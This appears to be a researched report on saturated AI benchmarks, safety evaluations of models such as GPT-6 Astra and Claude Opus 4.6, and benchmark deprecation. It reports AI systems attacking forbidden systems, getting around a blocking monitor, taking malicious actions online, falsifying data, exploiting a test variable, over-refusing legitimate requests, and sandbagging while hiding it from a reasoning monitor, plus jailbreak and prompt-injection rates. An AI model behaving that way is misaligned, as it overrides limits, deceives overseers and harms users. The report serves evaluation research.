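OpenAI had other AI models write these prompts to defeat its earlier models, and says those models' low scores are therefore expected. Astra's high scores are harder to dismiss, since half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. But a model that scores 97.3% is still vulnerable to an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 2.7% chance of success, 25 attempts give about an even chance of at least one success. Astra also did better than earlier models on another OpenAI test, in which attackers adapt over several turns and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt.

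Allowing repeated attempts also reveals more risk from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email to redirect an AI agent. OpenAI has dropped two older prompt injection tests because recent models saturated them. On its current test, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the share that succeeded fell by a factor of 18. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra on 1,810 attacks from its own collection. Within 15 attempts per scenario, an attacker would succeed against Astra in an estimated 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both tests show an improvement, but Gray Swan's shows only a threefold reduction, and the remaining risk would matter to a company that gives an agent access to its bank account.

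### No failures on one test, many on another

Some of OpenAI's tests of whether models obey restrictions have also reached their ceiling. In one, OpenAI gave models very hard problems from ExploitGym, an academic hacking benchmark, and planted a second copy of the answer in a nearby system that the models had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the forbidden system in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting. Astra never did, and it solved 1.3% of the problems legitimately. When a second AI model blocked one of its actions, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around that model in 5% of runs, while Astra never tried.

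The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested similar restraint in another setting and found failures. It gave Astra difficult simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra took malicious actions against outside targets, such as inventing fake identities and contributing malicious code to an open-source project unrelated to the challenge. When AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was out of bounds, the number fell to 2 of 500 runs.

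A reader who saw only the zero from the ExploitGym test could have concluded that Astra respects boundaries when hacking. OpenAI warns against this conclusion because the test covers only two planted services. AISI's result is limited too, because other language models simulated the whole environment and Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be fake. It might therefore behave better on a real network. The same doubt applies to the zero, since a model may resist a planted temptation because it suspects a test.

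Broader tests still record failures, so they can show whether the next model does better. Across simulated office tasks, Astra caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 3.4% of cases, and in 3.0% when it had instructions on when to ask for confirmation. In another test, it tried to work around a warning or access error in 19% of runs, down from 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

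### Biology tests that no longer rule out danger

OpenAI's risk policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two danger levels for biology. At the High level, a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. At the Critical level, it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or do all the engineering without human help. OpenAI sets an indicative threshold for each test, and usually bases the High thresholds on human experts' scores. The table gives the High thresholds and Astra's results.

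| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended (errors in published protocols) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished protocols) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column is needed because Astra's safety training makes it refuse some questions. On the 60-question tacit knowledge test, it answered 38 correctly and refused or only partly answered 16. The ordinary score would put Astra well below the threshold, but leaving out those 16 questions gives it 38 of 44, or 86%, which is above the threshold. Without this correction, Astra's refusals would have looked like a lack of dangerous knowledge, and someone who later got past them would have had access to that knowledge.

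OpenAI suspects that models have saturated the tacit knowledge test and are close to saturating TroubleshootingBench, and it may retire both. A score of 63.5% on TroubleshootingBench is far from 100%, so either the highest achievable score is low or scores have stopped improving. The practical effect is small in either case. Astra exceeds three of the four thresholds and OpenAI already treats it as High as a precaution, so a test that can't distinguish further gains no longer affects the decision.

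The remaining question is whether Astra is Critical, which OpenAI assesses with four tests that leave more room for scores to rise. Three are new and use unpublished laboratory data. In the fourth, the model predicts how well altered versions of a virus used in gene therapy will package their genetic material. Astra scored 0.528 on this test, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.529 and below the threshold of 0.600. It also scored below the thresholds on the new tests. These results are better evidence than a saturated test could give, but they depend on where OpenAI set the thresholds. For the new tests, OpenAI relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it acknowledges that setting the thresholds is difficult.

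A low score can be as uninformative as a saturated one. In a test that OpenAI has now retired, the model had to pick the one protein out of five that binds to a target. Astra scored 0.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.6%, although picking one protein at random would be right 20% of the time. The models were not told how many of the five were correct, so they may have failed by choosing the wrong number of proteins. OpenAI also found that some earlier versions of Astra had inferred the number from a variable in the test software whose name contained "single_true". Another retired test used a computer model's predictions as the correct answers, so a high score could have meant that Astra had learned to copy that model's mistakes.

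SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found a similar difference between question sets and practical tasks. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* rated that model as highly capable on all of SecureBio's biology benchmarks. Astra then scored slightly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on one of SecureBio's question sets (65.9% against 66.5%) and 6 points lower on another, although it set a record on a third. But when asked to rebuild AI models for biology from published papers, a version of Astra without refusal training reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The first two question sets did not show this gain.

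### What novices do in a laboratory

Question sets also don't test whether someone who knows an answer can carry out an experiment. Hong and co-authors tested this with 153 novices in a randomised laboratory trial, published in February 2026, that used AI models from mid-2025. Of those who had AI help, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

The result is a reason not to treat a high score on biology questions as proof that a model would make a novice dangerous, but it is weaker evidence that AI help has no effect. If the two groups were about equal in size, four people succeeded with AI help and five without it. The 95% interval for the difference then runs from about 9 percentage points worse with AI help to about 6 points better, so the data are compatible with AI help nearly doubling the success rate. The trial also cannot show what effect a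 model more than a year newer would have.

In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic also reports that the model did better than Claude Opus 4.5 across a set of biology tasks but was slightly less helpful to participants in a trial with experts. The protocols produced in the trial still contained critical errors that would have made them fail. Anthropic concluded that the model was below its next threshold for biological and chemical weapons, but said this was less clear than it would like.

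So the laboratory trials make a release look safer than the question sets do. But they are slow and expensive, and a developer that releases new models every few months will often have to decide whether to release one before the trial of that model ends.

### Replacement tests that fill up within months

Cyber tests have become outdated faster than biology tests. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated all of its current cyber evaluations, so they could no longer track progress. The model solved close to 100% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, but it had 30 attempts at each. Allowing that many attempts pushes scores to the ceiling early, because a model with a 10% chance on each independent attempt would solve a task 96% of the time. On CyberGym, with one attempt, the model scored 66%. Anthropic also based its judgement on internal testing,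 which showed signs of abilities it had not expected so soon. Saturating the tests did not breach a formal limit, because Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold.

OpenAI has retired the two benchmarks it used to decide whether a model reached the High level in cyber attack, again because they were saturated. One of the tests it now uses is ExploitBench, in which a model must turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser into working attacks. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning setting tested. OpenAI suspects that contamination explains part of this score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different flaw from 2024 and used that instead.

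To check whether contamination had inflated Astra's earlier score, OpenAI built a version of the test from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data end. Astra again took full control of the software far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found two previously unknown flaws. Contamination had probably inflated the earlier score, but that score still pointed to a real danger.

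OpenAI also added SRE-Bench, which asks models to work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. The benchmark uses 19 private programs to avoid leaks. With four attempts per task, Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%, so the benchmark was already near its ceiling in the first system card where OpenAI used it. Tests by Irregular, a security company, are further from their ceiling. On its hardest suite, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, and neither solved any of the seven in the top category.

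The UK AI Security Institute has had a similar experience with tests of long attacks. It built a simulated network in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps, and a model completed all of them for the first time in April 2026. The institute can still use the test to measure how often and how cheaply models succeed, but reaching the last step is no longer a warning sign of a new ability.

Even when harder tasks exist, the way testers count successes can largely determine the result. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's estimate for one model in 2026 was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model had cheated. If a developer had set a danger threshold of 40 hours, the counting method would have determined whether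 the model crossed it.

For the most serious decision on Astra, OpenAI did not rely on benchmarks alone. It had the model attack a widely used browser and an operating system while its experts supervised for safety but offered no ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some protections, and 12 hours later it had one on the official release. Its attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cyber attack. A demonstration like this has no ceiling problem, because one success proves the ability. A failure would have proved much less, since a longer attempt or better tools might have succeeded.

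### A staff survey in place of a benchmark

When Anthropic decided whether to release Claude Opus 4.6, it had run out of tests for a danger it still wanted to rule out. Under its policy, a model crosses one threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic had chosen benchmark scores below which it could easily rule this out, and Claude Opus 4.6 roughly reached them.

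Anthropic then relied mainly on staff members' impressions of the model and a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 believed the model could do the whole job with current or near-future tools, but some thought it might with sufficiently powerful ones. That was plausible, since an experimental set of tools had more than doubled the model's performance on one automated test.

It is reasonable to prefer the employees' judgement to the benchmark, because the tests consisted of short tasks, while the threshold concerns months of coherent work with other people. Passing the tests therefore does not show that a model has crossed the threshold. But outsiders cannot repeat the survey, and the 16 employees surveyed work for the company that wants to release the model. Anthropic called such assessments difficult and subjective, and for that reason had already promised to publish a report on the risk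 of sabotage for each model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. With these reports, the safeguard no longer depends entirely on whether the employees are right.

Mowshowitz judged in *Claude Opus 5* that by July, Anthropic's tests of autonomy were fully saturated and the company was relying mostly on impressions. OpenAI's benchmarks for this risk still have some room for higher scores, after it replaced one that was becoming saturated and another that contained unsolvable problems. Astra fixed 32 of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments (78%), which OpenAI says is below its threshold for High. With so few bugs, the standard error is about 6 percentage points.

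### Models that recognise a test

Safety tests can also mislead when a model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. The model can behave better on a propensity test than it would in use, or deliberately do worse on a dangerous-capability test, which researchers call sandbagging. Both make a release look safer than it is. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that signs of evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run.

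Astra shows more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI had Astra continue real coding conversations from its own staff, 9.6% of the runs contained reasoning that showed awareness of being tested, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found such reasoning in 41.1% of Astra's runs at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Because of the high awareness and the short testing period, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way.

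OpenAI checked how far awareness of being tested could explain Astra's good behaviour in the coding conversations. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misconduct than GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 57% fewer in conversations where neither model mentioned a test. This is decent evidence that Astra did not improve merely by noticing tests, but the check misses awareness that a model doesn't put into words. Anthropic's analysis, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, suggests that Claude can often tell a test from real use without writing this down.

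Sandbagging may be even harder to detect. OpenAI instructed Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to do badly on WMDP, the test of knowledge useful for attacks, and their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. It also told them to hide this from a monitor that read their reasoning. The monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate mistakes but less than 11% of Astra's. Because the models were following instructions, the experiment doesn't show that Astra sandbags without being told to. But it means that relying on a low score on a dangerous-capability test now requires more trust in the model.

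Old public tests are probably the easiest for a model to recognise. It may have seen their questions in training, along with papers and web pages that describe them as tests, and their formats are familiar even when the questions are new. OpenAI says that results from a model that reasons about its grading can be treated much like results from a contaminated test. It also found considerably more of this reasoning on the ExploitGym problems than in the conversations based on real work. However, Astra's reasoning there was mostly about whether a task was deliberately impossible, which has more to do with the task's difficulty than its age.

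None of these results isolates the effect of a test's age. Researchers could measure it by giving a model an old public test and a new private one with matched questions, and comparing how often it recognises each. They would also need to test models released before the old test, to check whether its questions just look more artificial.

### Which cases are safetywashing

Developers disclosed most of the problems described here themselves, and OpenAI published AISI's and Apollo's unfavourable findings in its own system card. This makes deliberate concealment unlikely in these cases, but the public record depends on developers being open about such problems, and a developer that didn't mention saturation would appear to have better tests.

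Internal tests can still stop a release. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal safety tests. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, so these tests were evidently not at their ceiling.

In the technical sense, safetywashing means presenting a gain in general capability as a gain in safety. OpenAI did the reverse with Astra's cyber results, presenting the higher scores as a greater danger and restricting the model accordingly. Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4.6 reflects the limits of what its tests could measure. Critics may think the company should have waited for better tests, but it did not present the saturated tests as evidence of safety.

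Astra's jailbreak scores exaggerate its progress because of how OpenAI chose the prompts, but general capability does not explain them well. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol score about the same on HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers for clinicians (60.8 and 60.5), yet Luna withstands far more of the jailbreaks. Robustness training and the choice of prompts probably account for most of the difference. OpenAI adds that some of Luna's higher scores may come from refusing too many requests, including legitimate ones.

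HealthBench comes closer to safetywashing. OpenAI describes it as a test of both performance and safety, so a model can score higher because it knows more, and readers may mistake the gain for safer behaviour. The original version also rewards long answers, and OpenAI believes scores on it are approaching a limit set by noise, although Astra scores only 58.3 out of 100. OpenAI corrects for length and recommends the newer Professional version for measuring progress. Given those warnings, calling HealthBench partly a safety test is imprecise rather than misleading, but a developer that quoted a higher score on its own as a safety gain would be safetywashing.

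The hardest case is OpenAI's claim that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. A more capable model may understand restrictions better, which benefits users, or it may only be better at spotting tests. If better test-spotting accounted for most of the improvement, the claim would be safetywashing even if everyone at OpenAI believed it. The result for conversations in which the model didn't say it was being tested counts against that explanation, and AISI's 12% shows how much the answer can depend on the test.

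## How benchmarks are repaired, replaced and retired

The makers of an outdated benchmark can fix its faulty parts, publish a new version or withdraw it. San Joaquin and colleagues set out a procedure for deprecating a benchmark, which means publicly advising people to stop using all or part of it to evaluate current and future models. They took the idea from Luccioni and co-authors, who proposed a similar procedure for datasets in 2022.

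### Grounds for deprecation

The procedure has seven criteria: saturation, contamination, statistical bias, a high rate of annotation errors, an obsolete task, assumptions that no longer hold, and semantic drift. Statistical bias means a model can score well by exploiting an imbalance in the questions. If 95% of the cases in an anomaly detection test are harmless, a model that labels every case harmless scores 95% without detecting any anomalies. Semantic drift means a word or label has changed its meaning since the benchmark came out. For example, an old test of offensive language may label a word harmless even though it has since become an insult.

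A benchmark needs only partial deprecation if its makers can fix the problem question by question, for example by removing leaked questions or rebalancing the cases. It usually needs full deprecation if its task is obsolete or it relies on an invalid assumption, because correcting individual questions would not help. For annotation errors, the choice depends on how common they are.

San Joaquin and colleagues set no numerical thresholds. They compare their criteria to case law, where precedents gradually settle what a rule means. This makes the criteria adaptable, but two reviewers could apply them to the same benchmark and disagree. For example, the criteria do not specify whether errors in 6.49% of MMLU's questions justify correcting the benchmark or withdrawing it. Fixed thresholds would have problems too, since changing a single statistical setting can move a benchmark from "very high"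 to "low" saturation.

The procedure has three phases. In the first, assessment, the makers regularly check the benchmark's top scores, published criticism and user feedback, and decide whether to act. In the second, they publish a report with their reasons, a timetable, any alternatives and advice on how to read old results. In the third, notification, they mark the benchmark as deprecated wherever they first published it, much as journals mark retracted articles, and contact important users directly. If the makers have run out of money or refuse to act, a government agency or industry body can follow the same steps, but it must give them a way to appeal.

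### A sample notice for SWE-bench

San Joaquin and colleagues illustrate the report with a fictional notice deprecating the first version of SWE-bench because of its real flaws. In the notice, an unnamed governance institution announces in May 2025 that the deprecation will take effect in November. It cites a 2024 review in which OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks it sampled. It tells users to switch to SWE-bench Verified and says that old results are no longer valid for comparison.

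The last instruction is stricter than necessary because SWE-bench Verified is a subset of SWE-bench. Anyone with a model's task-by-task results can calculate its score on the 500 remaining tasks without running the model again. A second sample notice, for the smaller SWE-bench Lite, takes this approach and advises users to drop the flawed tasks and reassess the old results on the rest. It cites a study that found the exact solution in the description of 4.3% of tasks, missing information in 10.0% and misleading suggestions in 5.0%.

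A recommended replacement can also fail quickly. An agency that had issued the first notice and followed OpenAI's advice would have had to switch from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro three months after the notice took effect, and to drop Pro within another five months.

### Larger, private and refreshed tests

Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger test sets, leaderboards with confidence intervals, and regular updates. They also want the makers of a benchmark to decide in advance when to revise or retire it. The evidence for these and other common remedies varies.

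Adding questions to a benchmark reduces the effect of chance on its scores. To tell a true score of 98% from one of 99% at the usual 95% confidence level, a test needs roughly 1,100 questions. But extra questions help only if the answer key is correct. If 1% of its answers are wrong, the errors are as large as the difference between the two scores.

Confidence intervals take almost no effort to report and show readers when one model's lead over another is too small to be meaningful, though they do not make a benchmark last longer.

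Private questions prevent a developer from training on the exact test, but they offer less protection if the public examples closely resemble the private ones. A developer can then have a model invent and solve similar tasks, check its answers with a program, and train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. After millions of such tasks, the model has in effect practised for the private test without seeing it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, believes this happened with the first two versions, whether or not developers intended it.

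The evidence in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) is that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the right colour for each number in a puzzle, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the colours. This shows that the model knew the format, which it could have learned from public web pages, but not how much practice had raised its score. The statistical comparison of private and public benchmarks is weak and does not settle that question either.

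Refreshing a benchmark's questions on a schedule is a good defence against leaks, because a model cannot have memorised questions that appeared after its training. It is less clear whether this also delays saturation. Akhtar and colleagues recommend it, but they recorded each benchmark's properties only once, so they could not measure the effect of later updates. They cite Dynabench, whose makers keep collecting new questions designed to make current models fail, as a promising example. But the leading models on LiveBench were almost tied despite its regular updates.

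A refresh can also change a test's difficulty, so its makers need to run a few older models on both the old and new questions before comparing scores.

Expert-written questions seem to last longer, but mostly because they can be harder. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems collection goes further, using problems that no human has solved but whose solutions a program can check. In other tests, models look for the best possible solution to an optimisation problem, so scores can keep rising after models pass the best human result. Such tests postpone saturation, but they cover only skills where a program can recognise success. An unsolved mathematical problem also stops testing for new discoveries once someone publishes a solution.

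Version numbers show which questions a score refers to, although they do not improve the test. San Joaquin and colleagues want the version to appear wherever the benchmark's name does. FrontierMath, for instance, has been corrected, so a score without a version number could be based on either of two answer keys that differ on more than a third of the problems.

### Three versions of ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is an example of a benchmark whose makers keep replacing it. The scores below were measured on different private test sets and under different cost limits, so they give only a rough idea of the pace.

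| Version | Released | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | About 20% (competition winner, 2020) | 87.5% (o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3.0% (o3, May 2025) | 92.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol, by August 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

In the first version of ARC-AGI, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best score on the private set rose from 33% to 55.5% during 2024. OpenAI's o3 then scored 87.5% on a second private set. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines whether that score was evidence of intelligence in o3 or of a weakness in the test.

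The second version of ARC-AGI kept the format but required more steps of reasoning. People need about 300 seconds for a typical task, up from 30 in the first version. At medium effort, o3 scored 53.0% on the old version and 3.0% on the new one. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) treats scores below 5% as mostly noise, so at first the new version could not distinguish between the leading models either. By the end of 2025, ARC Prize had verified scores of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 per task, and 54% for a system built around Gemini 3 Pro, at $30 per task.

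*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) interpreted drops in scores between the benchmark's first two versions as a sign of "fundamental limitations in compositional generalization", the ability to combine known rules in new ways. That conclusion looks premature because GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on the second version. Scores may have dropped only because the new tasks were harder.

The third version of ARC-AGI replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. The model gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation made the private games harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them. It published 25 games and kept 110 private, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one.

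The score on a level depends on how many actions the model needs compared with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions / model actions)².

If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that needs 20 earns 25%, and one that needs 40 earns about 6%. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus, and later levels count for more. A score of 0.50% therefore does not mean that a model won one game in 200.

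For the same reason, the foundation's comparison of 100% for humans with less than 1% for AI is misleading. The human figure means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, while the AI figure compares the AI's efficiency with that of the median player who finished each level. An average person would fail some games, and so would probably score well below 100% on the AI scale.

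### Two results for GPT-6 Astra

Even with a new set of games, the foundation still had to decide how to run the test. It announced that its official leaderboard would use no special harness, because researchers can write their own strategies into one. A team at Duke University built a harness after studying three of the public games. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with this harness and 0.0% without one. In another game, it scored 0.0% both ways.

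General-purpose harness features also affected scores. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* described running GPT-5.6 Sol in a harness that kept the model's earlier reasoning and compressed long conversations. With this harness, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

When Astra came out in September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that it scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000 in the Standard harness, where a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The report also gave a score of 99.9%, at a cost of $19,000, in the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between turns and compresses long conversations. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s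 AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. If OpenAI's two settings would triple Sol's score on the private games too, the fair comparison with Astra's 99.9% would be around 23%. Astra is far ahead either way, but the mixed comparison exaggerates its lead. TNW admitted that its launch coverage had made this mistake.

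OpenAI also quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who said that Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels. That is hard to reconcile with 62.7%, so he presumably meant the adapter runs, or only the levels that Astra completed.

Neither score is wrong, because the adapter's features are not specific to these games and customers can use them. But whether the benchmark is saturated depends on the harness, since the Standard harness leaves 37 points of room and the adapter leaves almost none. Identifying a score therefore requires the harness as well as the version number.

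### What a saturated benchmark can still teach

Replacing a benchmark as soon as its scores reach the ceiling can waste useful information. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, using the example of CORE-Bench Hard, which requires an AI agent to reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* describes how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher outside the benchmark's team, got much better results by changing the harness and correcting a few grading errors.

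When Nadgir and colleagues read the agents' logs, they found errors in 15 of the benchmark's tasks and shortcuts in 20, such as answers included in the files that came with the task. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to reveal these problems. This is a good reason to audit a benchmark again when scores approach the ceiling, even if it passed an audit at release.

The corrected version, CORE-Bench v1.1, has 39 tasks and was saturated from the start. The best agent solved all 39, but with so few tasks the 95% interval for a perfect score runs from 91% to 100%. Five other agents solved 38. The test could still show differences in cost, since GPT-5.3-Codex scored 97.4%, the same as GPT-5.4 at high effort, for about 60% less money.

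It also showed how much scores depend on the harness. GPT-5.4 at medium effort solved 94.9% of the tasks when run in OpenAI's Codex CLI, but 51.3% in CORE-Agent, the benchmark team's own harness. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and another harness, OpenCode, but the two runs had different outcomes on 12 of the 39 tasks. Each setup solved some tasks that the other failed, which the averages don't show.

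Nadgir and colleagues then asked five agents how confident they were in their answers. The agents succeeded in 93% of runs but reported an average confidence of only 32.1%. Their confidence also predicted success no better than guessing, though this finding is less certain because each agent failed only about 14 times.

To check whether the high scores carried over to other fields, the team tested 12 setups on 19 more tasks, mostly from engineering and physics. The setups averaged 90.8%, slightly below the 94.0% on v1.1. However, the team had removed five tasks and regraded one after examining these agents' failures. It did not examine their successes in the same round, so these changes probably raised the scores a little.

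In a small experiment on whether agents help people, five of the paper's authors reproduced results from 20 papers, in 25 sessions with an agent and 25 without. The sessions without an agent took 2.11 times as long, and five of them hit the three-hour limit. But the participants knew when they had help, and nobody checked whether the reproductions were correct. The papers also didn't come from CORE-Bench, so the experiment raises the question of whether agents help people but doesn't show what the old benchmark can still measure.

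These results show that a saturated benchmark can help a buyer choose between agents. They would be less useful to a developer worried about a dangerous skill, who needs harder tasks to find out whether the new model can do harder things than the old one.

### Joining many benchmarks into one scale

Another approach is to combine benchmarks so that no single one has to stay useful indefinitely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used 1,324 scores to place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses the same method with newer data and different units.

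The method resembles the Rasch model for exams, but it works with whole benchmarks instead of individual questions. It assumes that

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the Rasch model. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores.

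On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, a gap of 1.05 units. On an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, they would score 83% and 93%, which looks like a modest gain. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4, the same two models would score 3% and 65%.

Two models can be placed on the scale without having taken all the same benchmarks. If an old model took benchmarks A and B, and a new one took B and C, then B connects them. With enough such links, the scale can cover years of progress, even though most of its benchmarks are informative for only a short time. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

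Linking old and new tests on one scale works only if some models score in the middle range on both. A model's scores of 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3% on ARC-AGI-2 are weak evidence of how much harder the second version is, because 3% could be noise. Ho and colleagues warn that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks for this reason. If a model reaches the ceiling on every test in the collection, the scale can give only a minimum for its capability, so new, harder tests will still be needed.

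Faults in individual benchmarks also distort the scale. The formula assumes that a strong enough model will score 100%. Suppose wrong answer keys limit scores on a benchmark to 90%, and a model scores 89%. With a slope of 1, the formula places the model 2.1 units above the benchmark's difficulty. Allowing for the 90% ceiling would raise that figure to 4.5. Other benchmarks in the collection reduce the error, unless they have similar faults. Leaked answers make the estimate too high instead. Many scores also come from outside sources that used different harnesses.

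A single scale also can't fully capture capability. Claude models did better than the scale predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, so the choice of benchmarks affects which company looks best. Even splitting one benchmark in two would change the result, because the method would give that benchmark about twice the weight.

The combined score can still be more informative than a typical benchmark. It explained 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. That supports using it to track general progress, but it is a poor guide to a particular danger because a large gain in hacking ability could barely change a score that also includes dozens of tests of mathematics, knowledge and reading.

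Ho and colleagues also tried to use the scale to detect sudden acceleration in progress. In simulations, it detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months, but it also raised false alarms in an average of 38% of simulations without acceleration. An alarm is therefore little more than a reason to look more closely.

### The costs of replacement

Replacing a benchmark disrupts the trend line of its scores. Putting the old and new tests on a combined scale repairs some of that damage if someone runs enough models on both tests while those models are still available. A benchmark's makers could therefore keep both versions running for a few months and publish each model's results on both.

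Retiring a benchmark can also remove a useful check for regressions, such as GPT-5.5's rise in unsafe answers on a nearly saturated test. San Joaquin and colleagues define deprecation as no longer using a benchmark for current and future models, except for purposes such as research and archiving. Deprecating refusal tests in this sense goes too far. It would be enough for developers to stop citing saturated scores as evidence of progress.

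Keeping a benchmark's questions private makes errors harder to find. Carlini could discover the grading errors in CORE-Bench because he had access to the tasks. Most of FrontierMath's problems are private, and it took Epoch AI's own review to reveal errors in 42% of them. An independent auditor with access to the private questions could reduce this problem, although every extra person who sees them adds to the risk of a leak. Testing also adds to that risk, because a company that runs a proprietary model on its own servers receives the questions. For this reason, ARC Prize keeps one private set of 55 games for testing commercial models and a separate private set of 55 for its competition.

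New tasks are expensive, too. To make ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation set up its own game studio, tested 414 candidate games on 486 people, and kept 135. Participants received $115 to $140 per session, plus $5 for each game they solved. If each person attended one session, the session fees alone came to about $56,000 to $68,000, not counting the cost of designing and programming the games. Six months after the benchmark's release, Astra nearly completed the private games used to test commercial models, at a cost of $19,000.

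## What developers must disclose, and who checks

Repairing or retiring a benchmark helps readers only if they can tell which version a score comes from and how the developer ran the test. Published results omit much of that information, and few laws require developers to disclose it.

### What benchmark papers and scores leave out

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review the 445 benchmark articles in their study. Besides checking for statistical tests, the reviewers looked for a definition of the ability or trait that each benchmark measures. They found one in 78.2% of the articles, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" often are. Only about 41% of the articles therefore gave a widely accepted definition. Just over half (53.4%) offered evidence that the test measured what its makers claimed. Without an agreed definition, it is hard to tell whether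 a score of 99% shows that models have the ability in question or only that they do well on the test.

The exact percentages are uncertain. When two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their average agreement was 0.524, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample came from academic conferences up to 2024, so it leaves out tests that companies released without peer review.

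*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy et al., 2024) assessed 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria, covering design through maintenance. For 14 of them, the developers had neither tested the same model repeatedly nor reported any uncertainty. Seventeen had no easy way to reproduce the published results, and another four allowed only some of the results to be reproduced. MMLU had the lowest average rating, 5.5 out of 15, while GPQA received 11.0.

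A good rating shows that a benchmark's makers were careful, but it does not reliably predict how long the test will stay useful. The best models now score about 94% on GPQA Diamond, despite GPQA's better rating. *BetterBench* has no criteria for retirement, because the team could not assess this for benchmarks still in use. It also gives every criterion equal weight, so comments in the code count as much as a test of statistical significance.

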